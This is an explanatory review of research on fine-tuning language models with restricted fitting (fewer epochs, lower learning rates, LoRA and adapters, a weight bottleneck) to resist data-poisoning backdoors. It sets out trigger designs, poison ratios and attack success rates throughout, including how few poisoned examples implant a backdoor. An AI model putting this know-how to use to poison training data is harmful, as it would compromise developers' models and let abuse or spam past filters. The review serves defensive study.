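# Limiting how closely a language model fits its fine-tuning data as a defense against backdoors

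## What is a backdoor in a fine-tuned language model, and how could weaker fitting keep it out?

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which may be a word, a sentence, a grammatical pattern or a style of writing. On all other inputs, the model behaves normally. Attackers commonly introduce backdoors during fine-tuning, when a developer takes a model pretrained on large amounts of text and trains it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Anyone who can add examples to that dataset can try to train a backdoor into the model.

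To defend against backdoors, developers can search the dataset for suspicious examples, screen inputs at run time or inspect the finished model. Limited fitting takes less work. Developers train the model for fewer passes over the data, in smaller steps or with fewer adjustable parameters, in the hope that it learns the intended task but not the trigger.

### From a poisoned review to a deployed classifier

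SST-2, a standard benchmark for this work, contains sentences from film reviews, each labeled positive or negative. Suppose an attacker creates poisoned examples by inserting the meaningless word "cf" at a random spot in some of the negative sentences and changing their labels to positive. The training split has 6,920 sentences, so a poison ratio (the poisoned share of the data) of 10% means 692 poisoned examples.

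The attacker uploads the dataset to a public platform. A developer downloads it, fine-tunes a clean copy of BERT, a widely used pretrained model, and tests the result on ordinary reviews, which doesn't reveal the backdoor. In *From Shortcuts to Triggers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a BERT model poisoned with rare words as triggers classified 90.94% of ordinary test sentences correctly, against 91.16% for an unpoisoned one. The developer then puts the classifier into a product, and the attacker can make it classify a hostile text as praise by adding two letters. The same attack on a toxicity or spam filter lets abuse or junk mail through.

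Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) show in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* that a trigger can completely reverse a model's prediction. Inserting "cf" before the word "lifeless" in a film review raised their backdoored model's confidence that the review was positive from 0.10% to 100%. They chose rare words as triggers because a common word like "the" would constantly activate the backdoor on ordinary text and expose the attack.

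Nothing unusual has to happen during training for this to work. In the notation of Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, the backdoored parameters θ_P are those that minimize

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c} L(f(x;\theta),y)\;+\;\sum_{(x^*,y_t)\in D_p} L(f(x^*;\theta),y_t)$$

where L is the loss (a measure of how wrong the prediction is), D_c holds the clean examples with their true labels y, and D_p holds the poisoned examples x* with the attacker's chosen label y_t. The developer sees one pool of data and pushes down one total. Training to the end makes both sums small, and a small second sum is the backdoor. Limited fitting is a bet that somewhere along the way the first sum is already low while the second is still high.

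### Who controls what

*Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) and *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) both assume that the attacker controls part of the training data and nothing else. The victim starts from a clean pretrained model, chooses every training setting and runs the training, but does not know which examples are poisoned or what the trigger looks like. These assumptions exclude attacks in which the downloaded model already contains the backdoor, such as the weight poisoning that Kurita and colleagues studied.

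The assumption about data is plausible. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, point out that much training data comes from user clicks, such as spam flags, or from scraped web pages, and that often nobody reads it. Reading it may not help much. Their attack leaves the trigger phrase out of the poisoned examples, and although their detection methods easily found about half of those examples, finding 90% required inspecting a large portion of the training set. Limited fitting is appealing in large part because the victim doesn't have to find the poisoned examples.

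### The four standard triggers

Most of the experiments use the same four attacks. Wu and colleagues' settings are typical.

- Inserted words (often under the name BadNets): the attacker puts the rare words "cf", "mn", "bb" and "tq" at random positions in the text.
- An inserted sentence (AddSent or InsertSent): the attacker adds a fixed sentence such as "I watch this 3D movie". For datasets that have nothing to do with films, *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023) used "no cross, no crown".
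- A fixed syntax (HiddenKiller): a paraphrasing program rewrites the whole text so that it opens with a subordinate clause, followed by a comma, a noun phrase and a verb phrase. "The plot drags" might come out as "when you watch it, the plot drags".
- A text style (StyleBkd): a paraphrasing program rewrites the text in a recognizable manner, usually that of the Bible.

Inserted words and sentences are easy to spot because they break the flow of the text. A trigger based on syntax or style has no single word for a filter to catch, but it changes far more of the input. Paraphrasing a review to add such a trigger can also damage its meaning, which makes the attack's success harder to measure.

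### Two metrics, and a floor under one of them

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs, without the trigger, that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. *BITE* (2022) counts only test inputs whose true label differs from the attacker's target, as do Kurita and colleagues, who call the measure "label flip rate". If the target is "positive", this excludes glowing reviews containing the trigger "cf", because the model would classify them as positive anyway. If the model classifies 950 of 1,000 triggered negative reviews as positive, the ASR is 95%. The victim can compute clean accuracy from held-out data but can't compute ASR without knowing the trigger.

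It is tempting to read an ASR of 10% as a backdoor that still works one time in ten. That would usually be a mistake. A model that never saw a poisoned example still gets some negative reviews wrong, and each one it calls positive counts as a success for the attacker. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, measured this floor by training BERT on clean data and then testing it on triggered inputs, and Liu and colleagues report the same comparison. Their figures for SST-2:

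| Trigger | Measured by | ASR, unpoisoned BERT | ASR, poisoned BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | Shen and colleagues | 8.92% | 100% |
| Inserted words | Liu and colleagues | 11.18% | 97.81% |
| Inserted sentence | Liu and colleagues | 21.93% | 99.78% |
| Fixed syntax | Shen and colleagues | 25.46% | 98.18% |
| Fixed syntax | Liu and colleagues | 25.22% | 95.83% |
| Text style (four styles) | Shen and colleagues | 79–85% | 91–95% |

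For inserted words, the floor is close to the model's ordinary error rate, as expected if "cf" doesn't affect its predictions. Kurita and colleagues got a lower floor of 4.2%, so it also varies between setups. The floor is much higher for syntax. Shen and colleagues attribute the high floors of the two paraphrasing attacks partly to paraphrases so odd that they no longer resemble anything in the training data, so the model misclassifies them. Other paraphrases change the meaning of the text, which makes the "wrong" label correct. The floor also depends on the dataset, and for syntax it was only 3.76% on OLID, a collection of offensive and inoffensive posts.

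The style row needs caution. With Bible style, Shen and colleagues' unpoisoned BERT had an ASR of 79.98%, but Wu and colleagues trained BERT on data poisoned with Bible style, applied their defense and measured 33.22%. It is hard to see how a defended model could get that low if four in five Bible-style negative reviews fooled any BERT. The 80% probably reflects Shen and colleagues' particular paraphrases or test set, rather than a floor for other experiments.

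Their remedy is sound regardless. They propose to report the difference between the two rates,

$$\text{ASRD} = |\text{ASR}(\text{poisoned model}) - \text{ASR}(\text{clean model})|$$

with both models tested on the same triggered inputs. For the syntax attack on SST-2 this gives 98.18 − 25.46, or about 73 points. By the same logic, a defense that brings the word attack down to 10% has done about all it can, while one that leaves the syntax attack at 45% still has some 20 points of backdoor to explain.

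A model that has barely learned its task makes more mistakes, and some of them will look like successful attacks. The defended model should therefore be compared with a clean model trained under the same limits on fitting, but few papers include one. The main results of Zhu and colleagues list no unpoisoned model, so a reader has to take a baseline from other work. Those baseline figures come from BERT, whereas Zhu and colleagues used RoBERTa, a related model.

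### What there is to restrict

Training changes the parameters in many small steps. At each step the program takes a batch of examples, computes the direction in which the parameters should move to lower the loss, and moves them a little that way:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

The learning rate η sets how far each training step moves the model's weights. An epoch is one full pass over the training set. With 6,920 examples in batches of 32, an epoch takes 217 steps, and ten epochs take 2,170. Training uses each example once per epoch, so cutting ten epochs to one reduces the model's exposure to the trigger "cf" and to ordinary reviews by the same factor of ten. Lowering the learning rate also affects both kinds of example. The defense can therefore only work if the model needs less training to learn the task than to learn the trigger.

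A lower learning rate should act much like fewer epochs. Zhu and colleagues treat many small steps as roughly equivalent to fewer large ones. This is a reasonable first approximation, because one epoch at 2 × 10⁻⁵ and ten epochs at 2 × 10⁻⁶ let the weights move about the same total distance. The equivalence is loose because the direction of the steps changes as the model learns.

The remaining restriction limits how many parameters fine-tuning can change. Full fine-tuning can change all of them. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) freezes the pretrained parameters and trains a small set, usually one added for the purpose. For example, adapters are small extra layers inside the network, and prefix-tuning adds a sequence of trainable vectors. Developers mostly use PEFT to save memory and computing time, so any protection against backdoors would be a side benefit.

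LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the PEFT method that matters most here. It leaves each chosen weight matrix W as it was and learns a correction ΔW to add to it. If x is the input to that part of the network and h the output, then

$$h = Wx + \Delta W x, \qquad \Delta W = BA$$

For a matrix with d rows and d columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. The shared dimension r is the rank. Full fine-tuning of a 768 by 768 matrix, a size that occurs throughout BERT, adjusts 768 × 768 = 589,824 numbers. LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 768 × 8 numbers in B and 8 × 768 in A, or 12,288 in all, about 2% as many. The rank also limits the kind of change training can make, because the output of ΔW depends on at most eight independent directions in its input.

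To explain why weaker fitting might keep out a backdoor, Zhu and colleagues start from earlier findings that a pretrained model needs few adjustable parameters to learn most language tasks. If the model has only a small number of them and the task uses nearly all of these, little capacity remains for learning the trigger. However, "If the text contains cf, answer positive" is a very simple rule, and a model with few adjustable parameters might learn it as easily as the task.

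### Where the idea came from

The idea of limiting fit comes from research on label noise, wrong labels that get into training data by accident. Arpit and colleagues reported in 2017 that neural networks learn simple patterns before they memorize noisy examples. Li and colleagues proved in 2020 that, under certain conditions, gradient descent with early stopping (ending training before the loss stops falling) is robust to label noise, even in networks with enough parameters to memorize every wrong label.

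In *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021) trained BERT to find names in news text after randomly scrambling up to half of the labels. Performance rose quickly, then reached a plateau for several epochs, during which BERT ignored the false labels and kept giving the answers that the rest of the data supported. After the plateau, it started to memorize the errors. With 30% noise, a model stopped on the plateau lost only 0.9% of its validation performance. A randomly initialized network of the same design showed no such plateau, so pretraining seems to create it. *Reason to Rote* (2025) reports a similar order in models trained on addition problems with some false sums. The models first gave the correct answers even to the falsified problems, and learned the false answers later.

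This is encouraging for a defender, but random errors differ from a backdoor in an important way. A model has to memorize random errors one at a time because they have nothing in common, whereas poisoned examples form a pattern because they share a trigger and a label. *NoiseBench* (2024) found that models memorized simulated errors late in training, as expected, but began memorizing real annotation errors immediately, so the separate phases disappeared. Real errors are presumably more regular than simulated ones, and a backdoor is more regular still, so a model might learn it early too.

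A defense might do better to rely on the rarity of poisoned examples than on their randomness. On one dataset, Tänzer and colleagues' BERT needed about 25 examples of a class before it predicted that class at all. But Wallace and colleagues planted a backdoor in RoBERTa by adding just 50 negative sentences about "James Bond", labeled positive, to a version of SST-2 with 67,439 training examples, a poison ratio below 0.1%. The model then misclassified every negative test sentence that contained the phrase. Even when the poisoned examples did not mention James Bond, the attack worked 49% of the time.

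The same paper offered early stopping as one of three defenses. Wallace and colleagues found that ending training sooner reduced the effect of the poisoning but also lowered validation accuracy somewhat. Two years later, Zhu and colleagues built a whole defense around this idea. They added a lower learning rate, fewer trainable parameters and a general claim, since disputed, that pretrained models learn the task before the trigger.

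## How much do fewer epochs and a lower learning rate reduce a backdoor?

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned all of RoBERTa-base's roughly 125 million parameters on poisoned data, varying the number of epochs and the learning rate. When the trigger was an inserted sentence, training for one epoch instead of ten lowered the attack success rate from 99.89% to 35.20%. The same reduction in epochs hardly helped against a syntax trigger on news stories.

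### The experiments

They used three datasets: SST-2, AG News (news stories sorted by topic), and HSOL (tweets labeled for hate speech and offensive language). They tested the inserted-word and fixed-syntax triggers on all three, but the inserted-sentence and Bible-style triggers only on SST-2.

To test shorter training, they held the learning rate fixed and trained for 10, 2 or 1 epochs. To test slower training, they trained for 10 epochs at rates of 2 × 10⁻⁵, 5 × 10⁻⁶, 1 × 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁷. The highest rate is an ordinary choice. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2025) mentions a backdoor-detection competition whose organizers used rates between 1 × 10⁻⁵ and 4 × 10⁻⁵. The lowest rate is 40 times smaller than the highest, and few developers would pick it unprompted.

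The epoch results are hard to compare across triggers because the fixed learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁵ for inserted words and Bible style but 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the inserted sentence and the syntax. One epoch therefore meant about a quarter as much training for the sentence trigger as for the style trigger.

### Why epochs and learning rate are roughly interchangeable

Adding up the training steps from the start of fine-tuning to step T gives the total change in the parameters:

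$$\theta_T - \theta_0 = -\eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla L_t(\theta_t)$$

Here L_t is the loss on the batch used at step t. If the gradient stayed at about the same value g, the total change would be about −ηTg, so only the product of the learning rate η and the number of steps T would matter. For a given dataset and batch size, the number of steps is proportional to the number of epochs, so epochs times learning rate roughly measures how much a model has been trained.

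In practice the gradient shifts toward the examples the model still gets wrong, and small steps follow that shift more closely than large ones.

Random batches also affect the result, because each batch's gradient is the average gradient over the whole dataset plus some noise. If the noise has size σ and is independent from step to step, T steps at learning rate η accumulate about ησ√T of noise. Taking ten times as many steps at a tenth of the learning rate leaves the contribution of the average gradient unchanged and cuts the accumulated noise to about a third (1/√10). Slow training therefore follows the average gradient more closely, and that average includes the poisoned examples.

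Many training programs lower the learning rate during the run, so the stated rate applies only to part of it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that poisoned examples placed at the end of fine-tuning were much less effective when the learning rate fell than when it stayed constant.

### Results for the inserted sentence and Bible style

The table gives the SST-2 results of Zhu and colleagues, sorted by the product of epochs and learning rate. A dash marks a combination they did not report.

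| Epochs | Learning rate | Epochs × rate | Sentence: clean accuracy | Sentence: ASR | Style: clean accuracy | Style: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 200 × 10⁻⁶ | 94.78% | 100% | 94.23% | 86.18% |
| 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 50 × 10⁻⁶ | 94.89% | 99.89% | 94.45% | 77.85% |
| 2 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 40 × 10⁻⁶ | – | – | 94.01% | 72.15% |
| 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 20 × 10⁻⁶ | – | – | 93.79% | 61.84% |
| 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10 × 10⁻⁶ | 93.03% | 86.95% | – | – |
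| 10 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 10 × 10⁻⁶ | 93.03% | 94.08% | 93.30% | 61.18% |
| 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 90.77% | 35.20% | – | – |
| 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 91.60% | 60.75% | 91.76% | 42.21% |

The sentence backdoor stays effective until training is heavily restricted, then weakens sharply. Between the first row and the two rows at 10 × 10⁻⁶, the product falls by a factor of 20, yet the ASR is still at least 87%. Halving the product again lowers the ASR to 35% or 61%, depending on how it is halved. Clean accuracy also drops by one to two points, so the model is starting to miss some of the task too. Zhu and colleagues describe this loss of accuracy as slight. It is small compared with the 65-point fall in ASR, but going from ten epochs to one still led to 75 more mistakes on the 1,821 ordinary test sentences.

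An ASR of 35.20% corresponds to 321 of the 912 negative sentences in SST-2's test split. The same model misclassified 168 ordinary test sentences. Even if all 168 were negative sentences misclassified as positive, adding the trigger sentence must have caused at least 153 of the attacker's successes. Some of those would have happened without any poisoning, since Liu and colleagues measured an ASR of 21.93% for an inserted sentence on an unpoisoned BERT. If RoBERTa has the same baseline, the remaining backdoor accounts for about 13 points of the ASR. That is a weak backdoor, but an attacker who can send many messages might still find it useful.

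The ASR of the Bible-style attack starts lower and declines gradually rather than suddenly, and it is still 42.21% at the lowest learning rate. Some of that probably comes from the paraphrasing rather than the backdoor, but measuring how much would require testing an unpoisoned RoBERTa on the same paraphrases.

### Is it better to cut epochs or the learning rate?

The table contains two pairs of sentence results in which the number of epochs multiplied by the learning rate is the same. In both pairs, ten epochs at a lower learning rate left a stronger backdoor than one or two epochs at a higher rate. When the product was 10 × 10⁻⁶, the ASR was 94.08% after ten epochs and 86.95% after the shorter run, with identical clean accuracy. When the product was 5 × 10⁻⁶, the ASR was 60.75% after ten epochs and 35.20% after the shorter run, although the ten-epoch run also had slightly better clean accuracy.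 The style results fit the same pattern, since ten epochs at 1 × 10⁻⁶ produced almost the same ASR as one epoch at 2 × 10⁻⁵, even though the ten-epoch run had half the product.

This favors cutting epochs, which also saves computing time. Zhu and colleagues don't investigate the cause, but it might be noise in large steps, or repeated exposure to each poisoned example while the gradient keeps adjusting.

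They also report no error bars, arguing that the effect is large enough without them. That seems fair for a fall from 99.89% to 35.20%, but less convincing for a gap of seven points. With 912 test sentences, sampling error alone gives an ASR near 50% a margin of about three points either way, and retraining with different random batches would add more variation. The 25-point gap is harder to dismiss, but it is one comparison on one dataset.

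If the product of epochs and learning rate predicts the ASR, a developer who trains for one epoch without lowering the learning rate will probably still end up with a working sentence backdoor. The 35.20% ASR came from one epoch at 5 × 10⁻⁶, a quarter of the ordinary rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. One epoch at the ordinary rate has a product of 20 × 10⁻⁶, which lies between the products for settings with ASRs of 87–94% and the product for a setting with an ASR of 99.89%.

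### Inserted words, syntax and the AG News exception

For inserted-word and syntactic triggers, Zhu and colleagues report that full fine-tuning with either fewer epochs or a lower learning rate substantially lowered the ASR in most cases on SST-2, AG News and HSOL, while clean accuracy changed little. They acknowledge that the model sometimes still learned the trigger within the range of settings they tried, and that training fewer parameters was somewhat more useful.

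The clearest failure was the syntax trigger on AG News, where neither restriction lowered the ASR by much. They suggest that RoBERTa learns this trigger easily because the paraphrasing program changes news stories so heavily. Their results with VGG16, an image classifier, are consistent with this explanation. Fewer epochs combined with a low learning rate gave some protection against a small patch stuck onto the picture, but neither restriction seemed to work against a pattern blended into the whole picture.

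Still, the syntax attack also rewrites the whole text on SST-2, and Zhu and colleagues singled out only AG News as a failure. Dataset size might be part of the reason. The standard training split has 120,000 stories in AG News and 6,920 sentences in SST-2. With batches of 32, one epoch on the full AG News split takes 3,750 steps, while ten epochs on SST-2 take 2,170. If Zhu and colleagues used the full split, their shortest run on AG News was longer than their longest main run on SST-2. Size can't be the whole explanation, because they report no similar failure for inserted words on AG News. But "train for one epoch" is poor advice unless it comes with a dataset size, a batch size and a learning rate.

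Zhu and colleagues also tested the restrictions with a small, harmless second task in place of the backdoor. They mixed 464 AG News stories into the SST-2 training set and fine-tuned RoBERTa on both. Cutting training from ten epochs to one lowered performance on the news stories from 92.79% to 83.92%, while SST-2 fell only from 94.95% to 93.68%. Ten epochs with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ gave 69.13% on the news stories and 91.93% on SST-2. The restrictions hurt the rarer task more, but the model still learned it, since random guessing among the four news topics would give about 25%.

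### Later experiments

More recent studies have mostly varied epochs and learning rates to understand attacks, rather than to test this defense again. Yan and colleagues used the most similar setup, fine-tuning RoBERTa-base on SST-2 and on a different hate-speech dataset, but they acted as an attacker who wants a backdoor that is hard to detect. They poisoned only 0.5% of the examples and trained at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ until the ASR reached 70%. The finished models had ASRs between 74% and 91%, and their clean accuracy was within about a point of an unpoisoned model's. A low learning rate alone therefore delays the backdoor, and the defender also has to stop training in time.

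*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares how quickly different attacks take hold by recording the first epoch at which the ASR reaches 90% while clean accuracy is no more than 5% below that of a clean model. Attacks strengthened by an extra term in the training loss took fewer epochs, but adding such a term requires control over training, so they fall outside the threat that limited fitting addresses. The same measure would help a defender decide when to stop training, which has to happen before that epoch and preferably well before it, since a backdoor with an ASR of 80% is still dangerous.

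Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, tracked ASR epoch by epoch in models that write short descriptions of code. The attacker wanted the model to output a fixed false description whenever a useless line of code appeared in the input. An unpoisoned model would almost never produce that exact description by chance, so the baseline ASR is close to zero.

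Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three models, CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART, on 10,000 examples. With five poisoned examples, the average attack success rate (ASR) for CodeT5 and PLBART stayed below 0.01% for the first three epochs, then rose considerably. With 5% of the data poisoned, the ASR was above 99% after a single epoch. Stopping early therefore helped with five poisoned examples but not with 5%. Training ended at ten epochs because the models' descriptions improved little after that, but this doesn't show how good the descriptions were after three.

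Longer training did not always strengthen the backdoor. With five poisoned examples and a fixed trigger, the attack success rate on CodeT5+ fell from over 90% at epoch 4 to about 25% at epoch 10. Wang and colleagues think the model had by then memorized the five examples whole and so no longer recognized the trigger in unfamiliar code. This is not a reliable defense, but it means the attack success rate can peak before training ends.

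Their batch-size results may be more useful to a defender. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the average ASR fell from over 80% with one example per batch to under 5% with 32. They kept the learning rate and number of epochs at their default settings, so a batch size of 32 meant about 1/32 as many steps and reduced the product of learning rate and steps by the same factor. CodeT5 and CodeT5+ lost only a modest amount of performance. Their scores on BLEU-4, which measures overlap with human-written descriptions, stayed above 17, compared with about 19 for clean training at the default settings. PLBART's score fell from 18.3 to 2.7, so the large batches had largely prevented it from learning the task.

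There is less direct evidence on larger models, but the first results don't suggest that short training is safe. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), Llama 2 7B reached an ASR of 93.20% after two epochs of LoRA training on data that was 1% poisoned. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* implanted a backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo in a single epoch. Lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% ASR from 20 to 90, out of 1,000. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) varied the learning rate for agents built from Qwen3-8B and found that they did not reliably learn the backdoor when the rate was too low, but that no single rate worked best across all the attacks.

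## Does training fewer parameters keep a backdoor out?

Switching from full fine-tuning to ordinary LoRA or adapters does not reliably keep a backdoor out. Zhu and colleagues found that neither method defended RoBERTa well under normal settings. Wu and colleagues later trained BERT with LoRA on poisoned film reviews, and the attack success rate (ASR) was still 96.16% when the trigger was an inserted sentence. Each group designed a stricter form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) that lowered the ASR much further. The small number of parameters may not be the reason, because one design probably also slows training and the other relies on clean data.

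### Many small updates

LoRA limits the rank of the update to each weight matrix separately. BERT-base has 12 layers, so adding LoRA to two matrices in each layer produces 24 updates. At rank 8, each update can respond to only eight independent directions in its input, but the 24 together can respond to 192. Zhu and colleagues call this a "local" low-rank structure and argue that the overall rank of the updates is what matters. Adapters and prefix-tuning don't limit the rank of their updates.

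Any directions that the task doesn't need are available for the trigger, and a rule as simple as "cf means positive" needs very few.

### Generating all the weights through one bottleneck

The remedy that Zhu and colleagues propose is a single limit on everything the PEFT method trains. It works as follows:

1. Take every weight matrix and bias vector that the chosen PEFT method would train.
2. Flatten each one into a list of numbers. A LoRA matrix with 768 rows and 8 columns becomes a list of 6,144.
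3. Join the lists end to end into one long vector V.
4. Generate V with a small network instead of training it directly:

$$V = \mathrm{Proj}_2(\sigma(\mathrm{Proj}_1(E)))$$

5. Use the numbers in V as the PEFT weights, compute the loss, and adjust E, Proj₁ and Proj₂ to lower it. The pretrained parameters stay frozen.

Here E is a trainable vector. Proj₁ compresses it to a few numbers, σ applies a nonlinear function to each, and Proj₂ expands the result to the full length of V. The bottleneck dimension is the number of values Proj₁ outputs, which can be as low as 1.

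This method trains more parameters than the plain LoRA it replaces, even with a bottleneck of width 1. If V holds the 24 LoRA corrections at rank 8, it contains 294,912 numbers. Proj₂ needs that many weights for each unit of bottleneck width, or about 9.4 million at width 32.

The bottleneck also doesn't rule out any final setting of the weights. At width 1, leaving aside bias terms, V is a single number multiplied by the weights of Proj₂, and training can change those weights freely. This version can therefore encode any backdoor that plain LoRA can. The bottleneck can only help by changing the path training takes.

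A short calculation gives an idea of how. Let z be the vector that comes out of σ, P the weight matrix of Proj₂, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to V, so that V = Pz. If z is treated as directly trainable, one plain gradient step at learning rate η changes V by about

$$\Delta V \approx -\eta\,\lVert z\rVert^2 g \;-\; \eta\, P P^{\top} g$$

The term with PPᵀ moves V only along the columns of P, whose number equals the bottleneck width. At width 1, this part of the step moves all the weights along one shared direction, which is consistent with a limit on the whole model. But the term with ‖z‖² is an ordinary step on V with a rescaled learning rate. If the entries of z are similar in size, narrowing the bottleneck from 32 to 4 makes that rate eight times smaller.

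Narrowing the bottleneck may therefore protect the model partly because it has a similar effect to lowering the learning rate. Zhu and colleagues used a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ for LoRA and adapters at every bottleneck width, so their results can't separate the two effects. Raising the learning rate as the bottleneck narrows would be a fairer test of the bottleneck itself.

### How well the bottleneck worked

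They trained RoBERTa-base for ten epochs at bottleneck dimensions of 256, 32, 4, 2 and 1. When they used adapters on SST-2 with inserted words as the trigger, narrowing the bottleneck from 32 to 4 cut the ASR from 97.15% to 8.11%. Clean accuracy fell from 94.51% to 93.68%, or 15 more mistakes on the 1,821 clean test sentences. The lower ASR is close to the 8.92% that Shen and colleagues measured on a BERT model trained without poisoned examples, so the word backdoor is essentially gone.

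LoRA and prefix-tuning showed the same general pattern, with the clearest benefit against inserted words. Against the inserted sentence and Bible style, Zhu and colleagues report these results for LoRA generated through the bottleneck:

| Bottleneck dimension | Sentence: clean accuracy | Sentence: ASR | Style: clean accuracy | Style: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 94.56% | 100% | 94.67% | 85.96% |
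| 4 | 93.96% | 98.36% | 94.01% | 61.51% |
| 2 | 92.37% | 65.13% | 92.59% | 58.77% |
| 1 | 92.81% | 42.21% | 91.43% | 60.86% |

A bottleneck of 4 was enough to stop the inserted-word backdoor with adapters, but with LoRA it left the sentence backdoor almost intact. Even with a bottleneck of 1, the sentence backdoor's ASR was nearly twice the 21.93% that Liu and colleagues found on an unpoisoned BERT. For the Bible-style backdoor, reducing the bottleneck from 4 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points and left the ASR unchanged.

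For the sentence trigger, the bottleneck still gave a better trade-off between ASR and clean accuracy than shorter or slower training. Two epochs of full fine-tuning left an ASR of 86.95% at about the same clean accuracy as the narrowest bottleneck. For Bible style, the bottleneck gave a worse trade-off, since full fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate reduced the ASR to 42.21% with slightly better clean accuracy than the narrowest bottleneck.

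The syntax trigger also remained partly effective. With 10% of the data poisoned and a bottleneck of 1, its ASR was 42.11%, about 17 points above the rate for an unpoisoned BERT. With 20% poisoned, the ASR rose to 65.90%.

Zhu and colleagues repeated their test with news stories mixed into the film reviews. At bottleneck widths of 32, 6 and 1, accuracy was 95.42%, 89.82% and 71.21% on the news topics and 94.56%, 93.47% and 92.20% on SST-2. As with shorter training, accuracy fell more on the rarer task, but the model still learned it, even at a width of 1.

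They also compared limited fitting with four defenses that look for suspicious words or inputs. One of these, ONION, deletes words that make a sentence less probable to a language model. It reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of inserted words to 10.20% but left that of the inserted sentence at 99.89%. Limited fitting reduced the ASR to 7.89% for words and about 42% for the sentence, syntax and style triggers. Its ASR was lower than that of all four other defenses on every attack.

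That comparison favors limited fitting, because the best restriction changed with the attack and a defender who doesn't know the trigger would have to choose one in advance. The result for the sentence matches the one for a bottleneck of 1, and the result for Bible style matches the one for full fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate.

### Plain PEFT with one setting for every attack

Wu and colleagues make a related complaint. In their view, cutting capacity with PEFT only works with settings carefully tuned to each attack, and it still struggles with triggers such as syntax. They therefore kept one setting per model. For BERT and RoBERTa they list ten epochs, a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a width of 8 for all three PEFT methods, which for LoRA means rank 8. The default poison ratio was 10%. The table gives the ASRs they measured for BERT-base on SST-2, with the range of clean accuracy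 across the four attacks in the last row:

| Trigger | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Adapter | Prefix-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 94.63% | 65.57% | 55.26% | 86.73% |
| Inserted sentence | 99.89% | 96.16% | 87.83% | 99.89% |
| Fixed syntax | 93.53% | 52.96% | 45.39% | 68.64% |
| Bible style | 77.19% | 57.24% | 60.96% | 63.60% |
| Clean accuracy | 91.0–91.7% | 88.6–89.1% | 86.6–87.3% | 88.5–90.2% |

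PEFT weakened most of the backdoors but removed none. Adapters generally had the lowest ASR and also the lowest clean accuracy, so they may have learned less of both the backdoor and the task.

On AG News, the results depended on the trigger. LoRA cut the attack success rate for inserted words from 51.25% to 3.28%, but the rate stayed at 100% for the inserted sentence and 98.16% for the syntax trigger. On Lingspam, a collection of long emails, adapters kept the success rate of every attack below 10%, but clean accuracy fell from about 99% to between 84% and 87%, which Wu and colleagues suspect was due to underfitting.

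They also trained RoBERTa-base on SST-2, as did Zhu and colleagues, which allows a rough comparison between plain LoRA and LoRA generated through a bottleneck of 1:

| Trigger | Plain LoRA, rank 8: clean accuracy / ASR | Bottleneck of 1: clean accuracy / ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 92.09% / 26.54% | 92.48% / 11.62% |
| Inserted sentence | 91.87% / 63.05% | 92.81% / 42.21% |
| Fixed syntax | 90.99% / 38.60% | 91.98% / 42.11% |
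| Bible style | 91.54% / 67.33% | 91.43% / 60.86% |

The numbers come from separate experiments, so small gaps mean little. The bottleneck has a clear advantage only against inserted words and sentences, and plain LoRA did about as well against syntactic triggers. This is surprising because Zhu and colleagues had found plain LoRA inadequate. The learning rate is a likely reason. The plain LoRA in this table was trained at a fifteenth of the rate used with the bottleneck, and a low rate also limits how closely a model fits its data. A developer who uses LoRA with a more typical, higher rate shouldn't expect these results.

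### Larger models and models that failed their task

For Llama 2 7B, Wu and colleagues reduced the LoRA rank to 2 and trained for five epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The attack success rate for inserted words fell from 98.13% without a defense to 16.56%, with a clean accuracy of 96.21%. But the rate for the inserted sentence was 93.53%.

The result for the sentence trigger is weaker evidence than it looks, because that model's clean accuracy was only 59.39%, meaning it misclassified about 740 of the 1,821 ordinary test sentences. If all of those errors were negative sentences labeled positive, about 81% of the 912 negative sentences would have counted as attack successes without any trigger. The other two attacks are better evidence against plain LoRA. ASR was 78.07% for the syntax trigger and 93.86% for Bible style, and both models classified more than 94% of ordinary sentences correctly.

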